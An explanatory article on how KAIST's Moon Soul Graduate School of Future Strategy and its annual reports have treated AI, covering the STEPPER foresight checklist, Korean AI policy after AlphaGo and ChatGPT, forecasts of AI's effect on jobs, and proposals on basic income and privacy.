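# Artificial intelligence in the future strategy reports of KAIST's Moon Soul Graduate School

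## What are the Moon Soul school and its annual reports?

The Moon Soul Graduate School of Future Strategy (문술미래전략대학원) is part of KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, a national science university in Daejeon, South Korea. The school specializes in foresight, the structured study of possible futures to guide present decisions, and offers master's and doctoral degrees. Its Future Strategy Research Center (미래전략연구센터) produces a thick book each year on the country's long-term strategy. These annual reports were first titled 대한민국 국가미래전략 (National Future Strategy of Korea) and later 카이스트 미래전략 (KAIST Future Strategy). They cover many subjects besides artificial intelligence, including batteries and food supply, and treat AI as one of several technologies that could change Korea's economy and international standing.

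KAIST established the school in 2013. It is named after Chung Moon-soul (정문술), a businessman who donated to the university. Lee Kwang-hyung (이광형) played a large part in setting it up and became its first head, according to IE University's *Chairs & Speakers*. He had done the same in 2001 for KAIST's Department of Bio and Brain Engineering, and he argued that future industries would depend on the convergence of information technology, biology and nanotechnology. The school's mission, as quoted in the Association of Professional Futurists' *Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST)*, also emphasizes technology: "Using technology-based-knowledge to solve problems facing both humanity and the Earth."

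Lee later became president of KAIST. The mechanical engineer Choongsik Bae took office as the new president on July 1, 2026 (KAIST, 2026). Seo Yongseok (서용석) heads the research center.

The school's annual reports differ from its academic work, much of which is quantitative. Jae-Suk Yang, a professor there who trained as a physicist, lists his students' work on his KAIST page. One student simulated competition between online platforms, another traced how a crisis in one country could spread through the world trade network, and a third compared real people's survey answers with those of a large language model.

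### The annual reports and the magazine

The research center is credited as the author of the reports, but many people write them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *2023 Megatrends, KAIST Future Strategy*, industry experts gather every year for the series to forecast large social trends and propose strategies. So a claim in one chapter is best read as the view of whoever wrote that chapter, and two chapters of the same book may disagree.

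The 2023 edition runs to 632 pages. Kim Young-sa (김영사), a commercial publisher, sold it for 25,000 won, and the newspaper printed extracts in a column of memorable passages from new books. This suggests a general readership, not only officials who might act on a national strategy. The theme that year was tech-geopolitics (기정학), the idea that command of technology decides power among states. The contributors named seven "game changer" technologies, including AI semiconductors, advanced biotechnology and 6G mobile networks.

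| Korean title | Publication date | Publisher | Subtitle or theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 대한민국 국가미래전략 (earlier editions) | – | – | – |
| 카이스트 미래전략 2023 | – | Kim Young-sa (김영사) | Tech-geopolitics (기정학) |
| 카이스트 미래전략 (other editions) | – | – | – |

Dashes mark details that remain unconfirmed.

For its first few years, the center also ran a magazine. KAIST's *See Futures* (2017) came out every season from winter 2013, the year the school opened, to summer 2017, for a total of fifteen issues. The editors wanted it to be a place where anyone who researches futures could exchange information and share recent results. Its audience was modest, with about 25,000 downloads in total and fewer than 3,000 for any single issue, according to the school's website. The editor's note in the last issue listed there opens with the 46th Davos meeting in January 2016, where the World Economic Forum promoted the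 phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for economic change that comes from AI, robots and connected devices.

### STEPPER

The method most closely associated with the school is STEPPER, a checklist of seven drivers of change: society, technology, environment, population, politics, economy and resources. The 2023 edition covers all seven as fields.

In May 2021, Lee, then KAIST's president, explained how to use the list at an online breakfast meeting for chief executives. As the reporter Kim Heung-soon summarizes the talk in *Uncertain Future, Predict with 'Seutepeo'*, Lee mainly advised forecasters to take the seven drivers one at a time, rather than look at everything at once, and work out concretely what each implies for the question at hand. Under technology, that could mean where a technology is heading and how Korean companies plan to adopt it. Under resources, it could mean what will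 still be available and how companies could use it. Forecasters then use their notes under the seven headings to set goals and make a plan.

Lee told the executives that "human" and "technology" matter most. He used "human" to mean a company's market as well as its staff. None of the seven headings is "human", so a user has to look for people mainly under society and population.

An extract from the 2023 edition's chapter on biotechnology touches on several of these headings. Its case for the technology, gene editing, rests almost entirely on developments under the other headings. Climate change and industrialisation reduce farmland while the world's population grows, and war adds to the strain, so states can use food as a weapon. Crops that withstand a harsher climate then become a source of national power.

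The same exercise works with AI. Suppose a Korean shipbuilder wants to know how physical AI, meaning AI that acts in the material world through robots and autonomous machines, will change its yards over the next ten years. Under technology, it would list what welding robots can do today, what their makers expect them to do in five years, and what rival yards plan to buy. It would then consider the effects under each of the other six headings.

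Population is a natural place to start in Korea, where the low birth rate is causing a steep fall in the working-age population, the so-called demographic cliff. Robots will fill empty jobs if older welders retire faster than the machines arrive, but if the robots arrive first, they will push out people who still want the work. The second case belongs under society. Seo told The Asia Business Daily that physical AI "changes the game of labor and production", and that it could bring enormous social costs if the country sees it simply as a way to replace workers. He wants social consensus before the technology arrives, which for the shipbuilder would mean talking to its welders before ordering the robots.

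Under economy, cheaper welding lowers the cost of a ship, but part of the saving goes to whoever supplies the software and chips, and that supplier may become a competitor. The 2023 edition has a chapter on this wider pattern, the "Big Blur", in which boundaries between industries fade and IT companies move into finance. Whether the yard can get the chips at all depends on politics, because the United States and China are competing over that kind of technology.

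Resources and environment overlap here because robots need computing power, which needs electricity. *Architecting a New Paradigm for Future AI Infrastructure*, KAIST's slides for one of its new AI departments, puts infrastructure at more than 70 percent of the cost of training AI and predicts that power efficiency will replace clever algorithms as the measure of competitiveness. The yard would count the electricity as a cost under resources and as carbon emissions under environment, perhaps with a credit for the steel that more exact cutting saves.

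Going through the list once is not enough, because the effects influence each other. For example, a ban on chip exports (politics) delays the robots (technology), and the problem becomes unfilled jobs instead of lost ones (population). Seven drivers allow 42 such one-way links, and users of the checklist have to notice for themselves which ones matter.

### What the checklist leaves out

A master's thesis from the school shows how much STEPPER has to be supplemented with other methods. *Future of 3D printing and industrial policy alternatives* (2015) used STEPPER only to find the drivers of change, together with big-data analysis and a technique called AHP. It then used AHP and network analysis to produce six scenarios, including a desktop factory, a shared workshop for prototypes, and a technology that remains limited to the most advanced industries. Finally, it proposed policies for each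 scenario.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) turns experts' judgements into weights. The experts compare factors in pairs and say how many times as important one is as the other. If there are only two factors, and the experts judge technology three times as important as population, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. With more factors, the analyst fills a square matrix A, in which the entry in row i and column j records how many times as important factor i is as factor j, and solves Aw = λw for the largest λ. The entries of w, scaled to add up to one, are the weights. They measure importance, not probability, so a weight of 3/4 on technology is not an estimate of how likely desktop factories are.

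Lee's account of STEPPER also lacks probabilities and a rule for deciding afterwards whether a forecast came true. Both matter for learning from past forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that Korean yards will employ at least a tenth fewer welders in 2035 than in 2025, anyone can count the welders in 2035 and score the forecast. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. This forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if employment falls that much and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Nobody can score "AI will reshape shipyard work" this way, and a checklist of headings tends to produce sentences like that.

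The annual reports contain some numbers. For example, the chapter on batteries in the 2023 edition repeats a prediction that the market for rechargeable batteries will grow more than eightfold in ten years. This prediction could almost be checked, but the extract in The Asia Business Daily does not make clear whether the market is measured by sales or storage capacity, and it gives no probability.

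Lee and Seo defend this kind of work differently. Lee recommended STEPPER as an aid to prediction, arguing that someone who divides the future into seven parts sees it more clearly and can set more definite goals. Seo treats the future as an object of "choice and design" rather than a domain of prediction. On that view, a scenario can be useful without coming true. For example, a warning of mass layoffs succeeds if it moves people to prevent them, even though it would count as a failed prediction under a scoring rule.

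This is a fair point about warnings, but it doesn't fully excuse the method, because design depends on prediction too. Seo's own warning about physical AI is a conditional forecast that heavy social costs could follow if the country thinks only of replacing workers. Anyone deciding how much to spend on avoiding those costs needs some idea of how likely they are. Lee's defence has a different weakness. He promises clearer prediction, but without a record of which predictions came true, it is hard to know whether users of the checklist get it.

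According to Yang's page, Byoung Kwon Ko, a doctoral graduate of the school, wrote a paper in the journal *Futures* that reviews thirty years of research on how to evaluate foresight. Another graduate, Sangjin Park, built machine-learning models to predict crashes in the Bitcoin market, a task with a clear right answer. So the school has people who can make and test numerical forecasts, even though its best-known checklist does not require them.

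### The Department of AI and Futures Studies

KAIST has recently added a second unit for futures research. On 11 December 2025 its board approved a College of AI with four departments, each starting with five full-time professors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST to Establish AI College with 300 Students*. Three of the departments cover AI models, hardware and the use of AI in industry. The fourth, the Department of AI Futures, covers ethics, policy, economics and "algorithmic norms", and is meant to train the policy experts who will shape national AI strategy. The college adds 300 places, two thirds of them for graduate students, and the government plans similar colleges at three other science and technology institutes by 2027.

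The department's name varies. KAIST's slides from June 2026 call it "FX (AI & Futures Studies)", next to the phrases "Guide the Future" and "Future Strategy". The department and the Moon Soul school began in different parts of the university, although the school is also named "Future Strategy", which could suggest that the department is the same school in a new location. An earlier KAIST campus map placed the school in the College of Liberal Arts and Convergence Science, next to the graduate schools of culture technology and of science and technology policy.

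Staff pages are the best evidence of how the two are related. Yang lists current posts as a professor at the school and an adjunct professor in the new department. An adjunct post is weak evidence by itself, though. In Money Today's *All 750 KAIST professors to become adjunct faculty of the 'AI College'* (2026), President Bae announces this change as part of a plan to turn the whole university into an AI-driven institution. The Department of AI Systems already lists 33 affiliated professors alongside seven core professors.

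Seung Kyum Kim, a professor of urban planning and future studies, held his post at the Graduate School of Future Strategy in September 2025, according to *Seung Kyum Kim*, his profile page at KAIST Urban Analytics Lab. By June 2026 the lab listed him as a professor in the Department of AI and Futures Studies and director of the Master in Future Strategy. He seems to have moved his main post to the new department while running a degree that bears the school's name.

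The two units seem to overlap, rather than one having replaced the other. Yang still lists the school as his main post, and in 2026 Seo was still speaking as head of its research center, which is credited as the author of the annual reports.

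## How did the reports' account of AI change after AlphaGo and ChatGPT?

In 2016, the year Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, Seo Yongseok predicted that an AI revolution would dismantle the human bureaucracy that runs Korea's government. The 2023 annual report, published shortly before ChatGPT's release, presented AI mainly as something states compete over. In May 2026, the school co-hosted a forum on AI as one of several simultaneous crises. The emphasis seems to have changed over this period, though only the 2023 example comes from an annual report.

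That limits any chronological comparison of the editions. The evidence for the 2023 edition is a newspaper review with three short extracts. The themes and chapter lists of the other editions remain unconfirmed, including the first edition after AlphaGo and the first after ChatGPT. The rest of this account has to rely on sources outside the reports, such as the research center's magazine, a forecast by Seo that other scholars summarized, and public events.

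### Before the match

The review of the 2023 edition appeared on 2 November 2022. If every edition came out in the autumn before the year in its title, the 2017 edition was the first that could respond to the AlphaGo match.

The boundary is clearer for the magazine, *See Futures*. Nine issues, from winter 2013 to winter 2015, came before the AlphaGo match, and six carry later dates, starting with spring 2016. The earlier issues average about 1,590 downloads and the later ones about 1,790, but the difference is probably not due to AlphaGo. The winter 2016 issue accounts for all of it, and KAIST dates all fifteen uploads to April 2021, so the counts may mostly reflect people who came to the magazine years later.

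Korea was already funding AI before AlphaGo. *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017) describes two national programmes. Exobrain started in 2013 and aimed at expert-level question answering, partly to close the gap with IBM's Watson. Deep View started in 2014 and aimed at software that understands video. Each received about 10 billion won a year, roughly 80 percent of it from the government. An author writing about national strategy in 2015 could therefore have treated AI as one technology among many, with a budget and a foreign competitor to catch up with.

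### Separating AlphaGo from Davos

The Davos meeting on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" took place in January 2016, and AlphaGo won in Seoul by four games to one that March. Both events could have changed what the school's contributors wrote that year, and the order of the Korean government's steps helps distinguish their effects. The dates below come from Sung and Hwang.

| Date | Step by the Korean government |
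|---|---|
| October–December 2015 | The science ministry runs an advisory committee on "intelligent information" |
| January 2016 | Ministries announce plans for a national strategy (the month of Davos) |
| March 2016 | The government publishes a strategy for the AI industry (the month of the match) |
| May 2016 | A joint council of officials and private experts begins work |
| September 2016 | A task force from across the government begins work |
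| 27 December 2016 | The government adopts a long-term plan, with tasks up to 2030 |

The advisory committee predates both events. The industry strategy came out in the same month as the match, so officials had almost certainly drafted much of it beforehand. Other governments were also working on AI policy. Britain's science office published a report on AI in 2015. *국내외 AI 정책 방향과 시사점* (공, 2017), a set of slides on AI policy in Korea and abroad, lists a Japanese AI strategy council set up in April 2016, a three-year plan China adopted in May, and a research strategy the United States published in October. AlphaGo was news in those countries too and may have influenced their decisions, but Korea would probably have produced some kind of AI plan without Lee Sedol's defeat.

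Sung and Hwang write that Davos and the "AlphaGo shock" together hastened Korean policy, and that the general public learned the terms "artificial intelligence" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" after the match. 공 likewise lists public interest in the Fourth Industrial Revolution among AlphaGo's effects. The match thus seems to have made the Davos phrase widely known in Korea. The December plan reflects both influences, since officials wrote it in the year of AlphaGo and gave it a title about responding to the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

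The research center kept using the Davos vocabulary after the AlphaGo match. The editor's note that begins with the Davos meeting dates from June 2017, fifteen months later. One opening line is not evidence of what the annual reports of those years contained, but it suggests that the center's editors still thought of Davos as the natural place to begin.

The two events encourage different ideas about AI. The Davos phrase groups AI with sensors, robots and 3D printers as the latest input to industry. Sung and Hwang warn that anyone who relies on it alone may see the change too narrowly, from the standpoint of manufacturing. They also cite the researcher Park Byungwon, who found that people had already announced a "fourth industrial revolution" for atomic energy in 1948, electronics in 1955, computers in the 1970s and information technology in 1984.

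AlphaGo drew attention to AI's resemblance to human thinking rather than its effect on factories. *The AlphaGo shock*, an editorial in the Korea JoongAng Daily, argued that the public was really struck by the program's ability to play "just as humans do". A strategist who starts from Davos will ask what AI does to Korean industry, while one who starts from AlphaGo is more likely to ask which kinds of judgement still need a person.

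### The intelligence revolution

The second question leads to the idea of an intelligence revolution, in which machines able to do mental work are changing society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Steam and electricity made physical power cheap, and people reorganised work around factories. If AI similarly makes judgement cheap, the institutions that exist to collect and ration human judgement, such as professions and ministries, have less reason to keep their present form.

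Seo applied this reasoning to the state in a 2016 forecast. As Sung and Hwang summarize it, the AI revolution will break up a bureaucracy built around people and replace it with smarter software. The rules for recruiting, training, assessing and paying civil servants will change, and the officials who remain will develop, maintain, repair and manage the systems. Sung and Hwang do not connect the forecast with an annual report, so it is safest to read it as Seo's own view. How the first edition after the match defined the intelligence revolution is unconfirmed.

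Seo went further than the government's own advisers, describing a future in which software takes over from the people who work in the ministries. Korea's National Information Society Agency, which Sung and Hwang also cite, called AI the most disruptive tool for reforming government so far. But the agency expected AI to support officials' decisions and government to focus more on results and less on procedure.

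Sung and Hwang doubted that "revolution" was the right model. They preferred to see AI as the next stage of a development that already included big data, cloud computing and connected devices, with AI as the platform that ties these together. One reason was that earlier Korean governments had built policy on slogans such as "creative economy", whose vagueness had caused confusion. In 2016 there was also little research to support sweeping predictions. Sung and Hwang found only about six social-science conference papers on the "intelligent information society", the government's name for an economy and society that run on data and AI.

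Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at KAIST, was also cautious. He said in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that press coverage of the match had suddenly taught many people about AI, but that he saw a gap between the coverage and the real technology.

If Seo was right, the structure of government offices should change as software improves, while Sung and Hwang's view implies that the same offices should survive with better tools. Improvements in AI alone don't show which view is right, because both sides expected them.

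### The 2023 edition and ChatGPT

By the 2023 edition, the reports' focus had shifted from the inner workings of society to Korea's place among other states. The edition's theme was tech-geopolitics, and its subjects ranged from the contest between the United States and China to what The Asia Business Daily calls a "100-year strategy" for making Korea a leader in technology. The newspaper's review mentions AI once, as "AI semiconductors", one of the seven game-changer technologies. The three chapter titles in the review concern digital transformation, biotechnology and batteries, and none contains the term AI. The reviewer may well have skipped some chapters on AI, and the total number in the book is unconfirmed.

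Still, the choice of chips presents AI as an industrial product and a field of national rivalry, which is closer to the Davos view than to the AlphaGo one. A country can manufacture chips, export them or refuse to sell them, so they are a good subject for a book about power.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four weeks after the review, so the 2023 edition could not have covered it and the 2024 edition was the first that could. How the 2024 edition covered generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code on request, is unconfirmed, as are the contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions and of any 2027 edition.

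As with AlphaGo, ChatGPT's influence on the 2024 edition is hard to identify, because rivalry between states was already the school's theme before ChatGPT existed. A 2024 chapter arguing that Korea needs its own large language model would fit either cause. A chapter about students handing in essays written by a chatbot would be much better evidence of ChatGPT's influence, because it concerns how ordinary people use AI, which has little to do with rivalry over chips.

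Statements outside the books give some hints. In March 2023, about four months after the review, Seo published a newspaper column titled *It's Not Technological Supremacy, Stupid*. Judging by its title, the column disputed the idea that winning the technology race matters most. That is striking because his school had just published a book on the race, but nothing in the title connects the column with ChatGPT.

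In a June 2024 speech in Daejeon, Lee Kwang-hyung, then KAIST's president, instead stressed ethical control of new AI technology and global cooperation on humanity's problems, according to The Korea Herald's *We must control new technology* (2024). The book's emphasis on rivalry and the speech's emphasis on cooperation can both be sincere, and their audiences differ. But the concern about control is about the technology itself, whichever country owns it.

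Seo's emphasis also shifted over the decade. In 2016 he wrote about software taking over office work in government, but in 2026 he warned about physical AI and called for social consensus first. The later warning leaves more room for people to decide than the earlier forecast, which describes what AI will do. Part of this difference may come from the sources, because the 2016 forecast is available here only in other scholars' short summary, which may have left out his qualifications.

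### The May 2026 forum

The school's most recent account of AI's place in the future comes from a forum on Korea's strategy for 2050. The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), a state institute that plans and evaluates research, announced it jointly with the school for 21 May 2026 in Seoul, under the theme "Designing a Sustainable Future in the Era of Multiple Crises". According to The Asia Business Daily's preview of the programme, *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously*, the organisers had four crises in mind: the transition to AI, climate change, demographic change and competition between states for technological dominance.

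Shin Dongpyeong, who directs KISTEP's foresight center, was to present five megatrends from a new national survey:

- social change and more diverse values
- AI, digital transformation and technological innovation
- demographic change and a shrinking society
- the climate crisis and sustainability
- uncertainty in the global order

The megatrends in KISTEP's survey correspond closely to five of the seven STEPPER headings: society, technology, population, environment and politics. Economy and resources have no megatrend of their own. The match doesn't prove that anyone at KISTEP used the STEPPER checklist, but it shows that the school's categories fit easily into official planning.

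No megatrend on this list is devoted to AI alone, but AI comes up in much of the programme. Bae Soonmin, co-chair of an AI forum at a Korean scientists' association, was to present a "human-centered" strategy for AI. Yoon Junghyun, of a national security institute, was to cover technological security. Park Byungwon, of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, was to discuss how to deal with the polarization and loss of trust that technological progress causes. He is probably the Park whom Sung and Hwang cite in 2017, when polarization was already one of his subjects.

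"Human-centered" was already the motto of the government's December 2016 plan, which promised a "human-centered intelligent information society". After ten years and two AI shocks, the stated goal had hardly changed. But AI had been the reason for the 2016 plan, and by 2026 planners were weighing it against other problems competing for money and attention.

The organisers probably listed AI as one of several equal megatrends because they thought its effects depend on the others, though they may also have thought it less important than Seo did in 2016. A country short of workers has different reasons to adopt AI from a country with high unemployment, and a country that can't buy chips may be unable to adopt it. The drawback of a list of equal megatrends is that it doesn't show which one could overturn the others. If AI can speed up research on energy or medicine, for instance, it should be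 ranked above the other trends.

### Checking the forecasts

No dated forecast of AI capability from the annual reports is confirmed. Seo's 2016 prediction is the closest equivalent from the school. The review by Sung and Hwang contains another prediction from the same period, which readers can compare with AI in late 2026.

Seo's forecast has no deadline, so it can't strictly be proven wrong, but some parts have held up better than others. He expected software to become capable enough to take over administrative work, leaving people to develop and maintain it. AI has since become very good at developing and maintaining software. It now writes much of the code at technology companies, although people still steer and review the work. Of the tasks Seo reserved for officials, managing the systems looks less likely to be automated than building them.

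The bureaucracy has survived. Seo was to chair a panel in May 2026 that would discuss, among other subjects, how to coordinate policy between ministries, and there would be little need for that if software had replaced them. So far, at least for government, this favours Sung and Hwang's view of the change as evolution over Seo's view of it as revolution. The capability arrived well before the reorganisation, so a forecast that treated them as one event was bound to get the timing of one of them wrong.

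Sung and Hwang reported a common expectation that AI would struggle to replace people in work that depends on persuasion, negotiation, art or judgement in complicated situations. They added that the timing and extent of AI's advance into intellectual work were open to dispute. In experiments, AI systems now match or beat human persuaders, which contradicts the expectation about persuasion. Employers may still prefer human negotiators, but for reasons other than their ability to persuade.

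## What do the reports expect AI to do to jobs?

Seo Yongseok, the research center's head, expects AI and robots to change people's roles at work more than they replace workers, and he expects young people to suffer first. These are his own views, from a February 2026 interview in The Asia Business Daily, *Physical AI Is a Solution to the Demographic Cliff*. What the annual reports forecast or recommend on jobs is unconfirmed for every edition. The Asia Business Daily's extracts from the 2023 edition don't deal with employment, but other chapters may.

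### Too few workers, and fear of machines

The interview starts from the paradox that Korea is short of workers, yet many of its workers fear automation. Hyundai Motor's union, for instance, strongly opposed the company's plan to bring in Atlas, a two-legged robot. Lee Kwang-hyung described a similar combination in his July 2025 column, *Korea's future hinges on national AI transition over next 5 years*, which listed a shrinking workforce among the country's main problems, alongside about 260,000 unemployed young people.

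Seo says two kinds of AI are putting pressure on jobs. Generative AI affects knowledge work such as writing documents, planning and analysis, while physical AI is entering manufacturing, logistics, construction, caregiving and agriculture. He says that in a country with a shrinking population, physical AI may look more like a necessity than an option.

In *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy* (2025), Chang, a sociologist at the Korea Labor Institute, cites an official projection that the working-age population will fall from 36.57 million in 2023 to 27.17 million in 2044, or by about 450,000 people a year. Bang Hyungjun, a colleague at the institute, draws the same conclusion as Seo, arguing in slides for a Korean-Japanese workshop in July 2026 that with such a steep decline, it is not a bad thing if AI replaces labour.

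A forecast by the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, gives a rough idea of how many jobs AI might remove. According to OECD's *AI-Driven Automation Projected to Cut 256,000 Jobs in South Korea* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the institute expects generative AI and automation to eliminate 256,000 jobs, mainly in middle- and high-skilled occupations, and to raise productivity by up to 3.5 percent over ten years. The summary's headline gives the job losses as a ten-year total, but its text gives them as an annual figure.

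The difference matters a great deal for Seo's argument. If the figure is a ten-year total, AI would remove about 26,000 jobs a year, or 6 percent of the annual fall in the working-age population, and Korea would still be short of workers. If it is annual, the share is 57 percent. Losses on that scale could offset most of the shortage, which would be smaller than the fall in population because many people of working age don't have jobs and a smaller population buys less.

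### Are the scarce jobs the ones AI can do?

Even if AI replaces as many workers as the country loses to retirement, it may not replace them in the same jobs. If a builder retires and an insurance company replaces a clerk with software, the country has an unfilled building job and an unemployed clerk. Physical AI solves the demographic problem only if it can do the work that employers can't find people for.

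Researchers estimate which jobs are at risk by scoring how well AI could do each task in an occupation. Chang and colleagues applied two such methods to Korean employment data. The first uses the average of an occupation's task scores and their standard deviation, which measures how much the scores differ. It counts a job as open to automation if the average is high and the deviation is low, because AI can then do nearly everything in the job. If the average is low and the deviation is high, AI can do a few tasks well and the rest badly, so it is more likely to help the worker, which economists call augmentation.

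Suppose a clerk has four tasks that score 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The average is 0.75 and the deviation only 0.05, so the clerk is at risk. Now suppose a care worker's record-keeping scores 0.9 and three other tasks each score 0.1. The average is 0.3 and the deviation about 0.35. AI could take over the records and leave the care worker more time for patients.

By this method, 9.8 percent of Korean workers have jobs open to automation and 15.9 percent have jobs open to augmentation. By the second method, which combines a job's exposure to AI with a measure of how well AI complements the person doing it, about 25 percent of workers fall in each group. The gap between 9.8 and 25 percent comes from the definitions, so neither number is a forecast of job losses. Both methods date from 2023, and AI can do much more office work now.

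By the second method, clerical and sales jobs make up much of the group at risk of automation, and neither is on Seo's list of fields for physical AI. Chang also cites a survey of Korean firms with at least 50 employees, in which 32.4 percent of information and communications firms had adopted AI, compared with 17.8 percent in finance and insurance and 3.8 percent in manufacturing. So far, then, companies have adopted AI mostly in offices, while Seo's case depends on what it will do in factories, on building sites and in care homes.

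Chang describes a Korean maker of electronic components that introduced AI to inspect its products for defects. The inspection team shrank from between 20 and 30 people to two or three, and the workers took on engineers' duties such as managing the AI and analysing data. Seo predicted a similar change, in which people move from carrying out tasks to supervising machines and handling exceptions. He added that this new role would not be open to everyone and that companies might need fewer people.

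As with the shipbuilder's welding robots, the effect on workers depends on whether the company was already short of staff. Answering the question for the whole country would require comparing the number of unfilled jobs in each occupation with what AI can do in that occupation. Chang writes that official forecasts of labour demand still come out only once a year and that there is not enough research on the skills employers want. Chang proposes adding data from online job advertisements, which would show much sooner where employers are still looking for people.

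Chang also doubts that physical AI will bring factory jobs back to Korea. When robots do more of the work, wages matter less to the cost of a foreign plant, and companies may find it easier to build abroad. On this view, physical AI can help Korean manufacturers maintain quality and control costs, but it is a poor way to maintain the number of manufacturing jobs.

### The value of skill

Seo warned companies against laying off skilled workers once the robots arrive. He said an experienced worker can estimate a temperature from the colour of a flame and notice a fault from a machine's vibration, which they learn from years on the job rather than from a manual. AI can come close to this skill by learning from data, but people in the workplace produce that data and remain responsible for safety and quality. "Skill cannot be stockpiled like inventory," Seo said, so a company that dismisses its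 experts will struggle to get them back.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes individual experts less scarce, though. A column from UNIST, a science university in Ulsan, describes a 2023 study of 5,172 customer-service agents at a large American company. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 14 percent on average, with a 34 percent gain for the least productive fifth and almost no change for the best fifth. The column concludes that if ordinary workers can perform like experts, expertise loses some of its scarcity value. Chang reports that AI also narrows the productivity gap between skilled and unskilled workers in Korean manufacturing.

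Both claims can be true. A steelworker's knowledge may be essential for training the system but earn that worker less afterwards, because the company can give it to a beginner. Seo's argument is strongest where conditions keep changing, because a new alloy or furnace makes old data less useful and somebody has to learn how it behaves before the AI can.

Skilled workers have to start as beginners. A company that keeps its veterans but stops hiring preserves its skill only until they retire, and in an ageing country many of them will retire soon. So Seo's advice to preserve skill requires companies to keep training young people, even in years when a robot would be cheaper than an apprentice.

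### Young people and office work

Seo thinks companies are likely to do the opposite. Hiring someone creates a fixed cost, he said, and where companies can't easily dismiss existing staff, they save money by hiring fewer new people, so young people lose out first. He expects the effects to spread next to women, then to workers with mid-level skills, and then to professionals.

Korean figures from 2025 fit the first part of this prediction. According to Chang, 45.1 percent of people aged 15 to 29 had jobs in August 2025, 1.6 percentage points lower than a year earlier, and the rate had fallen for sixteen months in a row. In a survey of 707 businesses, 64.6 percent had hired university graduates into full-time entry-level jobs in 2024, the lowest share in four years.

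It is less clear whether AI caused the decline. Chang attributes part of it to companies that hire less because they expect AI to improve, but also reports that studies of Korean data had found no job losses from AI use and no sign that companies adopting AI were shrinking their workforce.

These statements are compatible because a company can stop hiring based on what it expects AI to do next year, before it has installed any. A study that compares companies using AI with companies not using it would miss this effect, since both groups may be hiring less. But a weak economy would also reduce hiring, and neither the youth employment rate nor the business survey can separate the two causes.

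An American study that Chang cites compares age groups within the same occupations. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 percent, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by more than 9 percent. In the least exposed occupations, employment of the two groups grew at similar rates. A general slump would not easily produce that pattern. The Korean youth figures in Chang's paper are not broken down by occupation, so they are weaker evidence for Seo's prediction.

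Chang reports that image generators have particularly reduced the number of designers with three to six years of experience in Korean game and webtoon studios, so the youngest workers are not always the most affected. Lead designers now produce the images themselves or give the work to students who are good with the software. A character design that used to take seven to ten days now takes one. Students may get some paid work this way, but the jobs they would have moved into next are disappearing.

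Seo places professionals last, although the Korea Development Institute expects most losses in middle- and high-skilled work. One possible reason is that professionals are better protected. Chang distinguishes between what AI can technically do and what society will let it do. When researchers adjust their exposure scores for accountability and social resistance, the scores of professionals and managers fall. For example, a hospital may want a doctor to sign a diagnosis even if software made it. That protects doctors who already have posts, but the hospital could still train fewer new ones.

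### Income support and retraining

Seo's main proposal is a national agreement on who pays for the transition. He said that Korea designed its employment, welfare and tax systems on the assumption that people work. If fewer people earn wages, the state collects less tax from them while more people need help. He discussed basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and basic services (provided by the state to everyone), and called them an issue of "a new social contract" rather than welfare. He didn't specify an amount or a tax to fund them.

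Paying a basic income of 300,000 won a month to each of Korea's roughly 52 million people would cost about 187 trillion won a year. Few people could live on 300,000 won a month, so at that level basic income would supplement wages rather than replace them.

Chang's proposals are narrower. Unemployment benefits mainly cover a gap between jobs, and Chang wants the safety net to also support people while they retrain or change careers. A clerk with an income during a course could then afford to learn a new occupation instead of taking the first job available. This works if there is a job at the end of the course, which is plausible while Korea is short of workers. Basic income is better suited to a future in which retrained workers can't find jobs.

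### Clem Bezold on "meaningful contribution"

The American futurist Clem Bezold takes that future seriously. He founded the Institute for Alternative Futures with the writer Alvin Toffler and the futures scholar Jim Dator, and came to Korea in September 2025 to receive the KAIST Future Strategy Award. It is unconfirmed whether the Moon Soul school awards the prize. The views in his 6 September lecture are his own.

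Clem Bezold suggested that AI and automation could let 25 percent of the population meet all of society's needs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Clem Bezold, Founder of IAF, Stresses Redesigning Society Around "Meaningful Contribution"*. He called for basic income, which pays people regularly, together with "basic asset" policies, which would give them some wealth of their own. He also urged his audience to imagine complete unemployment, even if it seems absurd, and to think about how AI would affect their own professions in five or ten years.

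He thought money would not be enough. He pointed out that depression and suicide increase when unemployment rises, and he wanted a society in which everyone can contribute something meaningful. This evidence may not fully apply to a society where three quarters of people have a secure income but no job. People who lose their jobs now usually lose income too, and they live among neighbours who still work. Being out of work might carry less shame in such a society, but it could still leave people without a purpose, which basic income doesn't address.

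In the newspaper's account, Bezold gave no date or calculation for the 25 percent. But the figure shows how much Seo's argument depends on the extent of automation. A quarter of Korea's present population is about 13 million people, less than half the working-age population projected for 2044. If Bezold is right, Korea will have far too many workers by the time automation goes that far, despite its low birth rate.

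## What do the reports propose on data, technological rivalry, ethics and law?

Most of the annual reports' known proposals on data aim to protect people rather than give AI developers more data. They come from an edition about "X-events", or extreme events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The Korean blogger hyobn summarized many of its chapters, but the summary may omit subjects that the book covers. This is apparently the 2022 edition, since neighbouring posts on the blog date from January and February 2022.

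### Data and privacy

The edition's clearest privacy warning is about the metaverse, a virtual world linked to the real one. Every action there leaves a log, so anyone who traces the logs could watch and control everything a person does. The contributors want personal data protected. They also want strong security, because one hack could paralyse the whole virtual world. The review mentions no proposal on who should own data or how much of its own data the state should publish.

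The chapter on self-driving cars explains how data limits what AI can do. The software learns from past driving, but edge cases, the unusual situations that matter most for preventing accidents, are hard to collect. If developers emphasize them too much, the car gets worse at ordinary driving.

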